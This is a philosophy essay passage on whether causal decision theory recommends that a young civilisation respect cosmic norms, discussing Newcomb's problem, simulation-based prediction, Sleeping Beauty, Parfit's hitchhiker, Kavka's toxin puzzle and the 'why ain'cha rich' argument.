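In the prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory recommends confessing, because your choice cannot affect your partner's. If r is the probability that your partner stays silent, confessing shortens your expected sentence by 3 − 2r years, which is always at least 1. Exact twins, who always think alike, will therefore both confess if they follow the theory. They will serve five years each, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

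Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side", one for each prisoner. Your partner's silence is like the million, because it is worth a lot to you and you cannot control it, and the years you save by confessing are like the thousand. Lewis calls confessing "ratting" because he considers it rational, though he admits that this is controversial. The comparison holds only if the prisoners are fairly similar. With these prison terms, even the evidential theory recommends confessing unless you are more than two-thirds confident that your partner will choose as you do.

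The twins matter for cosmic norms because Bostrom suggests that members of the host might coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Suppose two civilisations will never be in contact, and each can take stars that the other would like left alone. If both are self-interested causal decision theorists, each will take the stars, even if it is confident that the other reasons in exactly the same way. So norms that rested on modelling alone would work only if members cared about one another's wishes or followed a different decision theory.

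### How philosophers divide

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 professional philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. (The figures total 101% because respondents could endorse more than one view.) A further 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

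Two-boxing is the most popular answer but falls well short of a majority. The survey covered philosophers in general, most of whom don't work on decision theory, so it is weak evidence about which answer is right. It also doesn't show how many philosophers accept causal decision theory. Some two-boxers think that evidential decision theory, properly applied, also recommends taking both boxes, and at least one causal decision theorist thinks that causal decision theorists should take only one.

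### Spohn's case for one box

That causal decision theorist is Wolfgang Spohn. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) writes that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 but had come to find this explanation self-pitying.

Spohn's argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. He introduces it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money if you intend to drink, whether or not you go on to do it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist is asking you to *decide* before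 midnight. That decision would cause both the favourable scan and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours' illness. So you should decide to drink, and at noon you should drink without reconsidering.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. He proposes that the predictions match the choices because the decision itself influences the prediction, whereas on the usual picture some earlier fact about you influences both. If he is right, deciding to take one box helps to put the million in it, and a causal decision theorist should decide that way. In the stars example, if the forecasts respond to the decision and are 95% accurate, deciding to hold back is worth 95 and deciding to take is worth 15. An evidentialist would reach the same figures, but Spohn counts only what the decision causes, not what it is merely a sign of.

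One difficulty for Spohn's account is that, in the usual story, you first hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them, after the predictor has acted. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one box all along, just by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to you. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having thought about it. But he concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

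Spohn's account also seems to leave out the agent's freedom to reconsider. Suppose you decided last week to take one box. You now see $1,000 that you could pick up without emptying the other box. If you can reconsider, the dominance argument applies as before, and if you can't, you have no choice left to make. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who expects to decide again later hasn't really decided yet. That may be a fair account of a firm decision, but it doesn't help someone who reaches the boxes undecided or finds that she can reconsider after all. She still needs a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and Spohn can only tell her that she should have been someone who wouldn't reconsider.

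*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. A strict causal decision theorist would object that this lets something other than an act's effects count in favour of the act.

Even if Spohn is right, his argument covers only forecasts that respond to a decision the agent has already made. A host might have sorted young civilisations by their planet's chemistry, or by the way their species evolved, before those civilisations had any view about contested stars. Their later decisions can't have influenced that forecast. In such cases, Spohn's theory agrees with Lewis's that a civilisation should take the stars if it cares only about the stars and admission.

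### What the agent cares about

Newcomb's problem stipulates that you want only money, and the textbook's prisoner cares only about his own sentence, but causal decision theory doesn't require either preference. Suppose you count your partner's years in prison as equal to your own. If your partner confesses, the two of you will serve 10 years in total if you also confess and 8 if you stay silent. If your partner stays silent, you will serve 8 years in total if you confess and 2 if you stay silent. Silence is now better in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends it, whether or not you and your partner think alike.

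Similarly, the civilisation might care about whoever wants the stars left alone. Suppose it counts their loss as a loss of d to itself. Taking is then worth 100p + 10 − d and holding back is worth 100p, so holding back is now better if d is more than 10. The verdict again makes no difference to which option is better.

Moral reasons can enter in the same way, because the theory requires the description of an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, including any moral reasons it has for respecting cosmic norms. Bostrom suggests that these norms may be part of morality itself, which would give the agent a moral reason to respect them, but this depends on a disputed view of what morality is.

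We may also owe the host deference for ordinary moral reasons, as the house guest and the train passenger do. Bostrom's closest example to the case of the stars is a new immigrant, who may have a moral reason to obey a law even if she thinks it mildly harmful, had no part in making it, and would not be caught breaking it.

The host may know more about morality than we do, but deferring to it for that reason is harder, because it hasn't told us what it thinks and we can rely only on our own moral thinking. Bostrom suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings with a different evolutionary history. He also suggests that we could preserve our options for using resources until we hear from the host or come closer to knowing what it knows. This would be a reason to leave the stars alone for now, but not necessarily permanently. He adds that the norms might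 require something of us in the meantime.

A civilisation can act on this without being sure of it. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a binding norm forbids taking the stars, and would count breaking that norm as a loss of 50. The expected loss is 15, which is more than the stars are worth, so under causal decision theory it should hold back. This would be true even if it were certain that nobody would ever find out. But it must care about doing right, and Bostrom warns that we can't take this for granted even in a later and better-informed humanity.

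## Does the chance of being simulated by the judge create a causal pathway?

The case for taking the stars assumes that the civilisation knows its choice comes too late to affect the verdict. If the judges forecast that choice by simulating the civilisation, it may not know this, because it might be the simulation. In that case the judges have not yet decided, and what it does about the stars will determine whether they admit the original.

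Neal uses this idea to argue that causal decision theory gives the right answer to every realistic or imaginable version of Newcomb's problem. In his view, the theory recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics and only one when it simulates the chooser's thoughts.

### Forecasts from statistics

Neal describes how someone could stage a Newcomb problem today. The predictor sorts people into categories and learns how often the people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that expects everyone to make the most common choice in their category will correctly predict 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. By randomising some of its predictions, it can correctly predict 77% of each group, which is more than enough for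 evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices.

Collecting the data would take some deceit. People don't always do what they say they would do, so the predictor would have to persuade its first participants that it could already predict them. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, but the psychologists later found a simple rule that would have used those answers to identify about 70% of the people who took one box and about 70% of those who took both. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

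The participants also mustn't know too much about the method. A game-show oracle might ask a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one, and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. A civilisation that knew how the judges classified newcomers, and what they had decided about its own class, would be in the same position.

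Neal also considers a case where you don't know the predictor's method. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their diet and the books they have read. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church membership lists, the library records or everyone's bowling scores. If you take both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, but you can only guess why. Whichever explanation is true, taking the second box adds $1,000. Neal argues that if you would take both boxes whichever explanation you learned, you should take both without knowing which one is right. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, rejects this step because he thinks that learning the explanation changes what your choice is evidence of, and so gives you a different problem.

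Neal also gives a simpler case, in which the predictor fills everybody's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Taking one box is then evidence that most people would, and therefore that the opaque box is full. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. Judges might treat young civilisations the same way, admitting all or none of them based on how a sample had behaved. Outside the sample, a civilisation that held back would end up 10 worse off than one that took the stars.

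### Does a very good forecast need a simulation?

Neal thinks that only a simulation could predict people almost perfectly, because small things can change a decision. A person's choice might depend on whether they happen to remember something, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation, so the simulation would have to include the room they are in as well as their brain.

If the world obeyed classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure a brain as precisely as it liked. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, but a rougher copy may be enough if thinking depends only on the brain's coarser features. Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious mind quite like the original, but that some people would often choose differently from their simulations. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would be much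 easier to predict, because the predictor could copy it exactly and run the copy on a faster machine. Neal doesn't claim that such a program should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would contain two conscious beings or only one.

Even if he is right about human choosers in general, a civilisation shouldn't conclude that judges with a good record must be simulating it. His argument concerns people whose thoughts could go either way, and a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict without a brain scan. A civilisation's decision about the stars might involve so many people that their quirks largely cancelled out, and the judges might then forecast it well from general knowledge. Judges millions of light years away also couldn't measure anyone's brain. They might instead run huge numbers of simulated histories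 and look at the ones most like ours, which Bostrom expects advanced members of the host to be able to do. So the civilisation should give some credence to being simulated, and the question is how much credence it needs.

### How much credence is enough

Suppose the judges run one simulation and admit the civilisation if the simulation holds back. A dependency hypothesis now has to include which of the two the agent is, because its act has different effects in each case:

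| | If it is the original | If it is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Gains nothing; the verdict is already fixed | Causes the original's admission, worth 100 |
| Take the stars | Gains 10; the verdict is already fixed | Causes the original's refusal and gains no real stars |

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Restraint gains 100 with probability s and loses 10 with probability 1 − s, so causal decision theory recommends it when

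100s > 10(1 − s), which means s > 1/11.

Holding back is the better choice if the agent's credence that it is being simulated is just over 9% or higher. If the agent thinks it equally likely that it is simulated or real, holding back is better by 50 − 5 = 45. Neal makes the same calculation for Newcomb's problem and finds that taking one box is better than taking both by $499,500.

This reason for restraint is entirely causal, since the agent isn't treating its choice as a sign of what the other one will do. The simulation's restraint adds 100 whatever the original does. Being admitted raises the total from 10 to 110 if the original is going to take the stars, and from 0 to 100 if it is going to hold back. For the same reason, the accuracy of the forecast doesn't appear in the calculation. It matters only indirectly, because if the model is too crude to have experiences like the agent's,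 the agent has no reason to wonder whether it is the model.

An original that holds back and gets in ends up with 100, while one that takes the stars and is refused ends up with 10. The advantage of holding back is only 45, half of that difference, because the difference depends on the choices of both the original and its simulation, and causal decision theory credits each of them only with the effects of its own act.

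The calculation assumes that a simulated civilisation gains nothing real by taking stars. It might still enjoy them while the program lasted, but even if it valued them at the full 10, the required credence would rise only from 1/11 to 1/10.

A more serious qualification is that s must be the agent's credence in being a simulation whose behaviour settles a real civilisation's admission. Neal points out that the set-up might have no real participant. The judges might be testing their software or exploring how an imaginary species would behave, in which case restraint in the simulation would help nobody. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences can also rule out being one. In that case Neal would treat the forecast like one based on statistics and take both boxes.

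### Whether the simulation would care

If the agent is the simulation, the reward for its restraint will go to the original, and the judges will probably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses. An agent that cares only about itself, whichever of the two it is, therefore gains nothing from either choice if it is the simulation. If it is the original, taking the stars is better by 10. So it should take them unless it is certain that it is the simulation.

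Neal accepts this but finds such an agent bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the original does and can never be sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that this kind of selfishness makes sense. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about their own future, which is what every decision affects.

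But people usually care about their future selves because they expect to become them, and the simulation won't become the original. Armstrong (2017) shows in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* how identical agents can want different things. Two nationalists may both put "my country" first but want opposite outcomes because they live in different countries. Two copies of a selfish person could disagree in the same way. Armstrong thinks this kind of selfishness is unstable, however, because agents able to change what they count as selfish would want to do so.

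Restraint can be better even if the simulation cares less about the original's admission than the original does. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, restraint is better as long as the simulation values the original's admission at more than a tenth of its full worth. An agent devoted to a cause meets this condition easily. For example, if a civilisation mainly wants less suffering in the world and admission would help, its simulation also wants the original to be admitted. The argument is weakest for a civilisation whose members want admission only for their own comfort.

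### Several unreliable simulations

Judges who couldn't simulate the civilisation reliably might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal considers the case of three simulations, assuming that the original and each simulation randomly take one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations then take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. He finds that the original does best if p is about 0.99983, which gives it an expected $1,000,000.08.

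That is only eight cents more than the agent would get if every version always took one box, but it shows that the agents shouldn't think of themselves as a single person who must always choose the same way. If only one of the three simulations takes both boxes, the majority doesn't change, so the original can occasionally take the extra $1,000 at very little risk. With the values of 100 and 10, the best probability of holding back is about 0.983, and the expected total is about 100.08.

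The agents themselves can reach the same answer. Each has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. A simulation's choice makes a difference only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Restraint is therefore better by

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 100 − (1/4) × 10.

This is zero when p is about 0.983. An agent does better to take the stars if it expects its counterparts to be more restrained than that, because its own restraint is then too unlikely to matter. If it expects them to be slightly less restrained, holding back is better, so small departures from 0.983 correct themselves.

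However, the expression is also zero when p is about 0.017, and below that taking the stars is better again. An agent that is almost sure its counterparts will take the stars expects to be outvoted, so it takes them too. If they all reason this way, the judges refuse the original, and no single agent could have prevented it by choosing differently. So causal decision theory doesn't guarantee restraint when the judges go by a majority, and its recommendation can depend on what the agent expected at the start. An agent with no idea how its counterparts lean might think it equally likely that none, one or both of the other two simulations will hold back. The chance of a split is then 1/3, and restraint is better by 22.5.

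### Rival rules for working out who one is

Neal assumes an even chance of being the simulation, which seems reasonable if the civilisation knows that the judges run exactly one. The appropriate chance is harder to determine if the judges may not run a simulation at all.

Philosophers discuss this kind of uncertainty using a case called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

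Armstrong sets out the two most popular answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty should keep her Sunday probability of 1/2 for heads, because she always knew that she would wake up. If the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers she might be. Only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads, so her probability of heads should be 1/3.

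The civilisation can treat "no simulation" like heads and "one simulation" like tails. Let m be its probability that the judges run a simulation. Its credence that it is being simulated should then be m/2 under the self-sampling assumption and m/(1 + m) under the self-indication assumption. The first exceeds 1/11 when m is above 2/11, or about 18%, and the second when m is above 10%. If m is 15%, the civilisation should hold back under the self-indication assumption but take the stars under the self-sampling assumption.

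Armstrong thinks that probability is the wrong tool for such cases, and asks instead what an agent would want all its copies to do. If the civilisation had considered this before the judges acted, and cared only about what happened to the original, it would have wanted every version of itself to hold back whenever 100m was more than 10. This is the 10% threshold again, which gives some support to the self-indication assumption. But a causal decision theorist who accepts the self-sampling assumption can reply that it is now choosing a single act, not a policy for all its copies. Unless it has bound itself in advance, it has no reason to follow the policy when its credence in being the simulation is too low.

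### A host that runs our whole world

The judges in these examples simulate a civilisation that also exists outside the simulation. Bostrom allows for a different kind of host, which runs our entire world as a simulation, whether or not an original exists, and may be able to reward or punish us. Under causal decision theory, such a host is like any other judge that observes our conduct.

Any reward would come to us, so even a selfish civilisation could have a reason to hold back. But restraint would always mean giving something up, because the simulated stars would be the only stars we had, and we would enjoy them as much as we could enjoy any. Let s now be our credence that we live in a simulated world, and e the amount by which restraint there would raise the chance of a reward worth 100. When e is 0.5, restraint is worthwhile only if s is above 0.2, the same credence a civilisation needs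 that judges are watching it.

There are arguments that s is quite high. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulated histories, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom imagines that a quantum event with even odds determines whether a simulator arises, and that any simulator would run a vast number of simulations. If there is only one world, we might think there is about a 50% chance that we are in a simulation. On the many-worlds interpretation, though, a simulator certainly arises in one branch. Its simulated people would greatly outnumber everyone else, even though that branch has only half the total weight, so we should be nearly certain that we are among them. Bostrom sets aside the self-indication assumption, under which we should be nearly certain even if there is only one world.

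It is much harder to argue that e is high, because simulators may not intervene. Bostrom says a simulation's purpose might require its makers not to interfere. He compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm, but wouldn't inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, because they want the choice to be the child's own. The parents could still leave the farm to a child who wanted it, and a simulator might likewise wait until we had chosen before intervening. Bostrom mentions religious views on which God shapes the fate of souls more directly after death. But if the simulator ended the program instead, our restraint would have gained us nothing.

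The argument about forecasts doesn't require judges to intervene in the simulation. Judges who want to know what an original will do have to leave its simulation alone to avoid spoiling the forecast, and they deliver their verdict outside the simulation. An agent that cares about the original can therefore have a reason to hold back even if nobody ever intervenes in its own world, but a selfish agent has one only if the simulator will eventually do something for it.

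We would also have to guess what a simulator rewards. Judges who simulate a newcomer's choice about contested stars presumably want to know whether it will leave those stars alone, so restraint is likely to count in the newcomer's favour. Someone who simulates a whole world might be studying history or looking for entertainment, and might prefer bold civilisations to cautious ones. Even if we were confident that we live in a simulation, we would still need some reason to think that the simulator prefers restraint, as we would with judges who merely watch.

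A simulator would also lack a neighbour's reason to object. A neighbour may want the stars for itself, but a simulator loses no stars of its own when simulated people use simulated ones. It might still disapprove on moral grounds, or take our conduct as a sign of how we would behave if it ever let us out. It might also stop the program to save computing power, since a settled star cluster could take far more computation to simulate than an empty one. Under causal decision theory, that risk would be a reason to leave the stars alone, but it would have nothing to do with being trusted.

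## Is it an objection that followers of the theory are trusted less and end up poorer?

People often have to trust someone before they know how that person will behave, as when a lender hands over money before finding out whether the borrower will repay. Judges might have to admit a young civilisation permanently before it can take the contested stars. If it cares only about admission and the stars, it will take them once it is inside, so judges who predict this will refuse it and leave it with 10. A civilisation they could rely on to hold back would get 100. Some critics think causal decision theory must be wrong about what is rational, because its followers end up worse off in cases like this.

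### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, and he offers her a large reward to take him home, which he can pay only when they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

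In later versions the traveller will die if nobody picks him up. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which argues for a rival theory, supplies some numbers. The driver is selfish, very good at detecting lies, and wants $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the deal. The traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and doesn't care about keeping promises as such. To see what happens if he follows causal decision theory, start with the last decision and work backwards:

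1. In town, he has $1,000,000 worth of life and can keep it all or give up $1,000. Paying can't affect the rescue, which has already happened, so he doesn't pay.
2. In the desert, he knows how he will choose in town, so he can't sincerely promise to pay.
3. The driver sees this in his face and leaves without him.

A traveller who would pay does better on average even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If she reads travellers correctly with probability r, a traveller who would pay gets r × 999,000 on average and one who wouldn't gets (1 − r) × 1,000,000. The first amount is larger when r is above about 0.5003. For the civilisation, which can still take the stars if the judges refuse it, the threshold is about 0.53.

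Parfit argues that the traveller cannot decide to pay, even though the decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller could make this decision, he would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, so he would not be the kind of person the example describes.

Most of us would pay the driver, but that may be because we would feel grateful or bound by our word. If the traveller would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise, causal decision theory would recommend paying, and the driver would take him. The example is a problem only for agents without such motives.

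### Why the evidential theorist doesn't pay either

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box contains the million. In town, she already knows that the driver rescued her. As Arbital points out, if she found herself refusing to pay, she would conclude only that the driver had misread her. She therefore values paying at $999,000 and refusing at $1,000,000, so she would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert too.

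The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Someone who follows either theory will take both boxes if she can see the million, so a good predictor will rarely put it there. In the ordinary problem, an evidentialist can protect herself by paying not to look into the opaque box before she chooses. A rescued traveller can hardly protect herself in this way, because she will notice that she is in town.

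So the hitchhiker case favours theories that recommend paying, but it doesn't favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. Functional decision theory recommends paying because, under it, the traveller should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure both in town and in the driver's forecast.

### The toxin puzzle

Paying the driver at least benefits her, which may be part of why it seems right. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, drinking the toxin benefits nobody. Spohn used a version of this puzzle to argue that a rational agent decides to drink the toxin and then drinks it. Kavka drew a different conclusion in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983).

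The reward is for intending at midnight to drink something the next day that will make you ill, not for drinking it. In Kavka's original version, a billionaire offers a million dollars, which would reach your account hours before you were due to drink.

You can't form the intention tonight while planning to drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's terms rule out hypnosis and incentives such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract that would give everything you own to your least favourite political party. Drinking isn't even a good sign that you have won, unlike taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the people who find a million are usually those who take one box. Your nephew, a private investigator, discovers that nobody has had the billionaire's offer before, or that past winners drank less often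 than past losers.

Kavka explains the difficulty by saying that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You can't form an intention just because you would be rewarded for having it, any more than you can form a belief for that reason. Causal decision theory would recommend forming the intention if you could, since that would cause you to get the money. It would also recommend not drinking when the time came, and if you know that you will follow that recommendation, you can't form the intention.

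Spohn and Kavka therefore disagree about whether being rewarded for deciding to do something can be a reason to do it. If Kavka is right, a civilisation that knew it would later have no reason to leave the stars alone would never sincerely intend to do so, and judges with a good enough brain scanner could detect that.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With its last step spelled out as a premise, it goes roughly like this:

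1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both.
2. Anyone facing the problem can foresee this.
3. A theory of rational choice should not recommend an option that foreseeably does worse.
4. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes.
5. So causal decision theory is not the correct theory of rational choice.

The first premise follows from the description of the problem. The third premise is harder to assess because "worse" could mean two things. Two-boxers do worse than one-boxers, but each does $1,000 better than she would have done by taking one box.

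In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward.

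Lewis did not think this should convince one-boxers. He looked for an argument, acceptable to both sides, that a predictor could reward irrational choices whatever rationality turned out to be, but he couldn't find one. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million only for people whose choice is irrational according to evidential decision theory. If taking one box were irrational, one-boxers could expect a million, so the theory would recommend taking one box. If taking both boxes were irrational, two-boxers could expect the million, so the theory would recommend taking both. If neither were irrational, the predictor would never leave a million, so taking just one box would cost $1,000 and would be irrational. Every case is contradictory. An evidentialist can therefore deny that anyone choosing rationally could knowingly miss out on such a reward, and Lewis called the result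 a standoff.

Lewis's argument is about what an agent expects at the moment of choice. The hitchhiker case is awkward for the evidentialist because she can foresee her loss before that moment. While still in the desert, she knows that the driver will rescue people who would later make the choice her own theory counts as irrational.

Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Newcomb's predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so it isn't rewarding irrationality. If a demon killed everyone who followed causal decision theory, that wouldn't count against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who received a flu treatment wouldn't count against the treatment. But Newcomb's predictor doesn't care which theory anyone follows, and neither does the driver in the desert, who just wants her $1,000. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should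 admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, and stop blaming the predictor for it.

### Unequal opportunities

Another reply is that one-boxers are rich because they had better options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are generally richer than people in economy. Flying business class won't make you rich, so their wealth is no reason to do it. Most one-boxers were in effect choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and they took the smaller amount, while most two-boxers were choosing between $1,000 and nothing.

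Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, traces this reply to Gibbard and Harper and says that Lewis and James Joyce endorse it. To support it, he imagines an observer who puts a million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who always takes one box will get much richer than a green-eyed person who always takes both, but she is rich because of her eyes, and she gives up $1,000 every time. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, since the predictor might scan people's brains for some feature that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Usually only people with the feature would then get the chance to win a million.

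An evidentialist can accept what Wells says about eye colour and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the eye colour case, you already know the colour of your eyes, so taking one box gives you no new evidence about it, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both. You probably know your bank balance too. But in Newcomb's problem, you don't know what the predictor found in your brain, and your choice is strong evidence about it.

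Both sides could agree that a fair comparison holds fixed whatever the agents' choices make no difference to. A causal decision theorist will then hold the contents of the opaque box fixed and find that two-boxers do better by $1,000. An evidentialist thinks that a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, so she will let the contents vary and find that one-boxers do far better. This deadlock is a good reason to reject the argument from riches, which refutes causal decision theory only if we already assume that causal influence isn't the kind of difference that matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Bales also rejects the argument.

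It is harder to blame unequal opportunities for what happens to the hitchhiker. The driver leaves him behind because of how he would choose in town, whereas eye colour has nothing to do with how a person chooses. A causal decision theorist can reply that the hitchhiker's character was already settled when he met the driver, and that he never turned down a lift. Both points are true, but they make following the theory sound like bad luck.

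### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

Wells also turns the argument from riches against evidential decision theory. He starts with a box that contains a $6,000 cheque if a fair coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same opportunities, so in this case the richer group chose better.

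Wells then adds a light and a predictor who has forecast whether you will pay for the box. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected you to take the box for free. It is off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected you to pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss decides. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

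Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and you pay for the box, it must contain the cheque, because the light would have been off if the box held an invoice and the predictor had forecast that you would pay. So the evidential value of paying is $3,000, compared with about $2,667 for taking the box for free. If the light is off, the values are about −$3,667 for paying and −$4,000 for taking the box for free. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 fee not to look and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average, including the fee. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

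According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that this comparison is unfair, because the two agents expect to make different choices later and so face different situations at the start. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If that makes comparisons of wealth unfair, the original argument against causal decision theory is unfair too.

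In a game that Weatherson devised to avoid Ahmed's objection, evidentialists win 42 points on average, and followers of a causal theory that Gallow developed win 127. The two theories recommend different choices only when a coin lands tails, but followers of Gallow's theory win more because of a prize of 400 that is available only when the coin lands heads. If that prize were below 60, evidentialists would win more on average, although neither theory's recommendations would change. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether it could support a theory like functional decision theory, which doesn't evaluate an act only by what is still to come.

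### Judging theories by their success

Greene thinks the argument from riches shows something, though it doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory. He proposes testing choices and theories in thought experiments, much as a pharmacist tests drugs, and the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies only the *act* and holds fixed everything it can't influence, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more than people who take one. If she varies the *decision theory* that people follow, and lets the predictor respond to each group, those whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million.

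Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks someone who cares only about what causes what can still favour one-boxing, even when both boxes are transparent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found something similar in an undergraduate class. Few of his one-boxing students were evidentialists. The one-boxers cared about being committed to one box, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent.

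Greene's approach differs from evidential decision theory in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it affects whether someone has the gene. Both experiments therefore favour smoking for anyone who enjoys it.

It is harder to turn this approach into a complete theory. Greene discusses three attempts:

- David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan was once the best option, an agent should carry it out later. The one-boxing plan is best before the prediction but not after it, and Gauthier doesn't say which time counts.
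- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out plans that she actually resolved to follow. She takes one box if she made that resolution before the prediction, but in the usual story nobody warns her in time.
- Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. Their choice then depends on how likely they would have thought it that the prediction was still to come, and Greene doubts that this probability has a definite value.

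Greene's approach supports cosmic restraint only if a civilisation's way of making decisions could have influenced those who judge it. If a predictor made its forecast before an agent was born, no theory the agent adopted could have influenced the forecast. Comparing the wealth of such agents tests whatever produced them, not their rationality. Likewise, if a host sorted young civilisations before any of their members existed, their success or failure gives them no reason to leave the stars alone.

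### The best act and the best kind of agent

According to the self-interest theory of rationality, each person should do whatever would be best for himself. Parfit considers whether it counts against the theory that its followers would do better with some other disposition. He concludes that the theory does not fail in its own terms, because it doesn't require anyone to be disposed never to deny himself. If being trustworthy would make someone's life go better, and he can make himself trustworthy, then according to the theory he should do so.

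Parfit distinguishes the best disposition to have from the best thing to do. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her on until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she could be sure of never overworking only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If happiness is what is good for her, she has the best disposition available, even though it leads her to overwork, which is worse for her. Likewise, someone who has made himself trustworthy may be better off for it even though paying the driver is a loss.

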